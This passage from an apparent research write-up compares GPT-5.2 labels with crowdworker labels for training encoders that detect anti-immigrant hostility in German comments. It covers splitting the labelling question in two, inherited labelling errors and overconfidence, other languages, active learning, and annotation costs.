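| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as good for training as the crowdworkers' when the number of comments was the same. Its larger set of labels was better for three of the four encoders and cost less than a tenth as much. However, the human training labels were not of the highest quality, because only one person had labelled each comment.

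Splitting the labelling task into two questions improved results. GPT-5.2 answered whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. When GPT-5.2 answered one overall question instead, it flagged 30% of the comments rather than 22%, and encoders trained on 3,800 of those labels scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower. The benefit may depend on the task, since Paschalides and colleagues found that splitting a definition into questions hurt more often than it helped. Here, the split separated hostility to immigrants from criticism of policy, a distinction that people also found hard to make. In a pilot with a single question, the annotators' agreement was only 0.18 on Fleiss's kappa.

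An encoder can also learn the labelling model's mistakes. On border control, GPT-5.2 flagged a share of comments 49 percentage points higher than the human annotators did, and all the other model set-ups had the same problem. Encoders trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels had confidence above 0.90 in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Many platforms send only uncertain cases to human reviewers, so reviewers would see fewer of these errors.

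German is not a low-resource language, and the method depends on a model that already labels posts well. It might work in Indonesian, where GPT-4o performed nearly as well as an encoder trained on human labels. It would fail in any language where the model's labels are little better than guesses, as GPT-4o's appeared to be on the Amharic video comments. Even in Indonesian, an encoder trained this way would probably flag counter-speech too often and miss unfamiliar slurs, because the model that labels its training data makes the same errors.

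Hakimi and colleagues also tried to get more out of human labels with active learning, in which the encoder repeatedly selects the comments expected to improve it most, and people label them. None of the four methods reliably beat choosing comments at random. The Llama filter had already removed irrelevant comments, so active learning might be more useful on an unfiltered stream. With 530 human labels from active learning, the encoders reached 0.70 to 0.71, only 0.02 to 0.03 below their scores with all 3,800. This matches the diminishing returns that Röttger and colleagues found in other languages.

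The price comparison leaves out the test set, which people still had to label. Several annotators labelled each of its 1,200 comments, including those from the practice rounds. This labelling took 4,350 of the study's 8,150 human judgements, so more than half of the human work would remain even if GPT-5.2 supplied all the training labels.
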